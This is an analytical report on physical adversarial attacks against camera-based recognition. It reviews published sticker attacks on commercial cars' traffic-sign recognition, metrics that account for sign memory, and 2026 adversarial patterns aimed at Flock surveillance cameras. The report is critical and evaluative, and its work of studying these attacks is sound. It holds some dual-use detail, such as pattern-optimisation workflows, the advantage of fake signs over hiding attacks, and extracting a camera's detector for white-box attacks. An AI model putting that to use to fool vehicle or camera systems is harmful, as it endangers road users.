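A single successful attack proves that the system has a weakness under the test conditions, provided the system gives the right answer without the attack. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings, did not work. Accuracy under the attacks tried is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst permitted attack. Establishing a lower limit requires a proof, such as a patch certificate.

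Running more random tests doesn't solve this. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who can search for one may find it quickly. Repeated trials do help estimate the success rate of a particular attack. If a printed sticker fails in all 30 independent trials, its true success rate under those conditions is probably below 10%, though that figure doesn't apply to other stickers.

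The four main kinds of test differ in what a success can prove.

| Test | What a success shows | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Digital simulation | The model errs on an input within the stated limits | Any way to get that input past a real sensor |
| Rendered scene | One pattern causes errors from many simulated views | Physical effects that the renderer leaves out |
| Print or playback, then recapture | A real object or sound causes errors through a real sensor | Other rooms, cameras and distances, and the rest of the system |
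| Live trial | The complete system errs while it is running | Enough repetitions, and often the cause of the error |

Each kind of test gives stronger evidence than the one above it that an attack works in the world. The speech attacks that succeeded in simulated rooms and failed in an office show how much an attack's success can drop between the second row and the third. A live trial also includes trackers, other sensors and safety checks that may correct the model's error, so tests on commercial vehicles provide stronger evidence than tests on any image dataset.

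Simulated attacks can provide better evidence than physical trials that a defence works. A researcher can run thousands of digital attacks, each designed against the defence, but can print only a few patterns and drive past them a few dozen times. A defence that resists a strong adaptive attack in simulation has therefore often passed a harder test than one that resists old patches on a real road. To combine the two methods, a tester can optimise patterns digitally against the defended system, render the best ones from many views, and print those that still fool it. The tester can then limit live trials to these few patterns, which are the most likely to succeed, and use a plain patch of the same size as a control.

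## Attacks on commercial products and complete systems

A recognition model is only one part of a product. A car that warns its driver about stop signs runs a detector on every camera frame, but other software controls when the warning appears, and the driver decides whether to brake. RAND, a US research organisation, therefore argues that the Department of Defense should judge adversarial attacks by whether someone could carry them out in the field and what effect they would have there.

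Several parts of a system can make up for a model's error. A tracker keeps following an object through frames where the detector misses it. A map may already list a stop sign that the detector misses because of stickers, and a driver who is watching the road will still see it. Radar can detect a vehicle despite a pattern that fools the camera's detector, though it can't read a sign.

Suppose stickers hide a sign from the detector on 80% of approaches, the map lacks the sign in 30% of cases, and the driver overlooks it 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, the car runs the sign on 2.4% of approaches. They may not be independent, because a driver who trusts the warnings may watch the road less carefully. Extra software can also help an attacker, as when Jia and colleagues made a tracker follow a false path.

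### One production car in 2019

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics supplier, claimed the first physical attack on a commercial recognition system. Without access to the system's internals, they used EOT to compute altered speed-limit signs on their own classifiers. They kept the changes in shades of grey so that people might mistake them for wear or sun damage.

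Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so the researchers first showed about 1,500 designs on a television and photographed the screen from various angles, 7 to 15 metres away. They then labelled the photographs with a classifier they had not used to make the designs, and counted only the views in which it recognised the unaltered sign. About 100 designs fooled the classifier in more than 90% of those views, and they chose by hand which of these to print.

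Morgulis and colleagues placed the printed signs among ordinary ones around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap. The team had expected fewer than 5% of designs to transfer, but the 40% covers only signs that had already passed the television test and been selected by hand.

The figure also depends on what counts as success. The researchers counted a wrong speed limit as a success, along with the freeze of about a minute that some signs caused for unknown reasons. They counted no reaction as a failure because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence, but it would be a success for an attacker who wanted to hide a speed limit from the car.

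### Four cars and 30 combinations

A result from one car may not apply to others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), published at the security conference NDSS 2025, tested four car models from best-selling US brands, all from 2023 or 2024. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car gave which result.

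Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which use stickers meant to make the car miss a sign. They chose three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. RP2 is the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, extended to detectors. SIB dates from 2019 and FTE from 2022. The researchers computed each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They drove past the sign three times for each of the 30 combinations of five functions, three attacks and two substitutes.

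The cars recognised the unaltered signs on every drive. The table shows the number of drives on which they missed the altered signs.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

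In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, it worked on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate and had reportedly fooled a commercial vehicle before, but it failed on all four cars. RP2 had the lowest rate but succeeded every time in one combination. The choice of substitute model also mattered, because RP2 worked only when computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB only when computed on YOLOv5.

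None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. Poor reproduction probably doesn't explain the failures, because the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time when tested as in the original papers, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

Three drives per combination is a small number, but more would have taken so long that the sunlight would have changed between tests. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%, and three failures are compatible with a rate as high as about 63%. The researchers argue that they can't calculate statistical significance for a combination whose results are all the same, but these limits are easy to calculate if the drives are independent.

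They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of them. Other models from the same brand may use different systems, so the figure is better read as the brands' market share.

### How cars remember signs

Poor transfer would explain a low success rate, but Wang and colleagues also found that a feature of the cars makes signs harder to hide. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past where the sign had been.

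Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. The stop-sign warning stayed on until the car passed the sign's location, and speed limits appeared on the display as the car passed it. A tracker usually discards an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

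A car that remembers signs needs to detect a sign only once on the way. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign and easier to make the car register one that isn't there.

Suppose a car has 20 separate chances to detect and memorise a sign. Stickers that hide the sign with 90% success each time must work all 20 times, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A fake sign needs to work only once, so even with a 10% success rate each time, it fools the car on 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of approaches.

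Both results assume that the moments are independent, which is unlikely because neighbouring frames look alike. If instead an attack worked either at every moment of an approach or at none, the stickers would succeed in 90% of approaches and the fake sign in 10%. Real approaches probably fall between these two cases.

### From frames to whole approaches

Most earlier papers averaged an attack's success over all frames or distances. This can be badly misleading for a car that remembers the signs it detects. If an attack never works on the first half of the approach and always works on the second, its average success rate is 50%. But a hiding attack with this pattern would always fail, because the car memorises the sign on the first half, and a fake sign would always succeed, because the car memorises it on the second.

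Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two measures for the whole system, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a fake sign appear:

SysHA = Π fᵢ^(d/(n·v·t))

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(n·v·t))

The distance from which the car normally detects the sign is d. The researchers divide it into n equal stretches, and fᵢ is the attack's success rate per frame in stretch i. The car travels at speed v and must detect a sign for time t to memorise it. The exponent is the number of periods of length t in each stretch, and Π is the product over all stretches. Multiplying the rates again assumes that the attack's successes are independent.

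Wang and colleagues illustrated the formulas with two to five moments, since a sign is usually visible for at least two to five seconds. With five moments and 50% success at each, a hiding attack works on 3.1% of approaches and a fake sign on 96.9%.

They then printed the three hiding attacks, measured their success outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, and computed SysHA for typical road speeds. The white-box tests used the detector that each attack was designed for, and the transfer tests used six others.

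| Attack | White-box, average over distances | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average over distances | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail overall if it works poorly over just one range of distances. In the white-box test, RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate is still above 50%, but its SysHA score is below 7%.

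Taking memory into account can also reverse the ranking of hiding attacks and fake signs. SIB's hiding attack has a higher success rate per frame than its fake sign. Once memory is counted, the fake sign scores 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% in transfer tests, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding attack. The fake-sign scores are calculated from tests on research models, as Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars.

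A defence against attacks that hide a sign only has to make the system detect the sign for a moment, but a defence against fake signs has to work the whole time.

### How much memory explains

The results from the cars don't match the memory explanation very well. Car 1 showed no memory in the tests, but all six attacks on it failed. Car 2 showed memory of both kinds of sign, yet it was the only car that any attack fooled. Something else, most likely poor transfer, must account for the failed attacks on car 1, and may account for many of the other failures. Wang and colleagues say only that memory might be a major factor.

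The formula for SysHA also suggests that the tests were unusually hard for the attacker. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to memorise it, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. Stickers that block each chance 90% of the time would then hide the sign on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The 6.67% may therefore be too low for ordinary roads, though motion blur at higher speeds could weaken the stickers.

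Map data can't have caused the failures, because no map lists signs that somebody has just put up on a roof. On a public road, a car that uses map data might identify a permanent stop sign even if stickers hide it. But for 12 of the 13 leading brands that offer sign recognition, the researchers found no evidence in manuals or on official websites that the system uses anything but the camera.

They reported the results to all four manufacturers. How later cars would respond to the same attacks is an open question. In 2026, University of Florida researchers tested striped patterns on an autonomous vehicle, but the patterns distorted its estimate of distance and did not affect its reading of signs, so the test doesn't answer the question.

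### Patterned clothes and a wrapped car

In 2026, several designs said to defeat surveillance cameras received wide press coverage. Many targeted Flock Safety, a US company whose roadside cameras record passing vehicles for police and other customers. The best-known project is noRecognition, by Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City. His software generates a pattern, tests it on a detection model, and adjusts it if the model still detects the person or object carrying it.

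TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports the researcher's claim that about 31 million tests had produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source models he tried. He says the models include software used in systems associated with Flock's plate readers, Axon's body cameras and Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. Even if he is right, an attack that defeats a model may not defeat a commercial product, as the results from the four cars show.

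Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, an Italian news article, relays the project's own caveats. The published scores come from software that simulated printing and capture and had full access to the models' parameters. On a detector extracted from a real camera, the best result was avoiding detection in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). The project also reports 90% on YOLOv5. It has not shown that any single pattern defeats all 11 models, so one shirt may not work against every camera.

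hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a post on an amateur-radio site, describes a sensible control. The project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size. The post lists the 11 models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition networks. If the list is right, the scores measure how well the patterns hide people and faces, and they provide no evidence about hiding a car.

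The evidence about cars comes from a demonstration at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, on 7 August 2026. Swearingen and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. According to Bitdefender, a security company, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge.

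Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." But the Czech news article *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, from Centrum.cz, points out that this was one test on one camera, and that nobody had published an independent audit, the raw logs or a complete video. He also has a commercial interest in the result, because the project sells patterned clothes and had raised over $40,000 on Kickstarter.

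A single missed car is weak evidence that a wrap works unless there is a control. In September, The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) summarised an analysis by Wired and 404 Media of a camera that hackers had taken down and opened. Its logs covered about 21 days and more than 50,000 vehicles, and included about 27,000 errors caused by full storage, as well as crashes and reboots. A camera in that state might sometimes fail to log an ordinary car. To rule this out, a tester would have to drive the same car past the same camera many times, with and without the wrap, and have someone independent read the logs.

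The same analysis suggests that it would be hard to hide a car reliably. The camera takes roughly 28 to 100 photographs of each passing object. Suppose one detection is enough to log a car, and the wrap has an independent 95% chance of defeating the detector in each photograph. If the camera took 28 photographs per pass, the car would go undetected on only 24% of passes. As with the stop signs, independence is doubtful because the photographs are similar, so the true figure could be much higher.

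Carscoops' later article *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) includes the condition "If You Turn Your Car Into A Blindfold" in its headline. If that means covering the windows, the disguise would be impractical while driving.

Another 2026 design, a Hawaiian shirt called Digital Camouflage by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert, has even less evidence behind it. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human* reports that he tested the shirt on YOLO, but gives no success rate and mentions no test on a deployed camera. Neither project has therefore presented an independent measurement on a deployed camera.

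Researchers have criticized weak testing of such designs since at least 2021. That year, Biometric Update's *Biometrics researchers play too fast and loose with flashy findings* described a study by researchers from Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere, who found that physical tests in this field were minimal, gave few details about the people tested, and were often an afterthought.

### Use outside research

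People outside research have started to try adversarial patterns. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) describes opponents of Flock cameras testing methods that range from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. The Kickstarter campaign shows that people will pay for patterned clothes, but it is not evidence that the clothes work. Most of these buyers presumably want privacy and do not intend to commit crimes.

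Some people use simpler methods. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who walks to a busy street a few times a week and blocks a camera's view with a sign taped to a roof rake. This is much like the bag over the stop sign that Gilmer and colleagues described, and anyone can see immediately whether it works.

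These cases do not show whether anyone has used an adversarial pattern to commit a crime or cause an accident. A successful attack might go unnoticed, since a camera that fails to detect a car raises no alarm, and an investigator may attribute the missed detection to an ordinary fault.

The stolen camera shows how outsiders could get better access to a commercial model. The hackers copied the data inside, and the device runs its own software for detecting people, vehicles and plates. Anyone who can extract that detector can attack it as a white-box model instead of relying on a pattern made for another model to transfer. But the camera reportedly doesn't read the plate numbers itself. That happens on Flock's servers, so an attacker who wanted the system to misread a plate still couldn't inspect the model that reads it.
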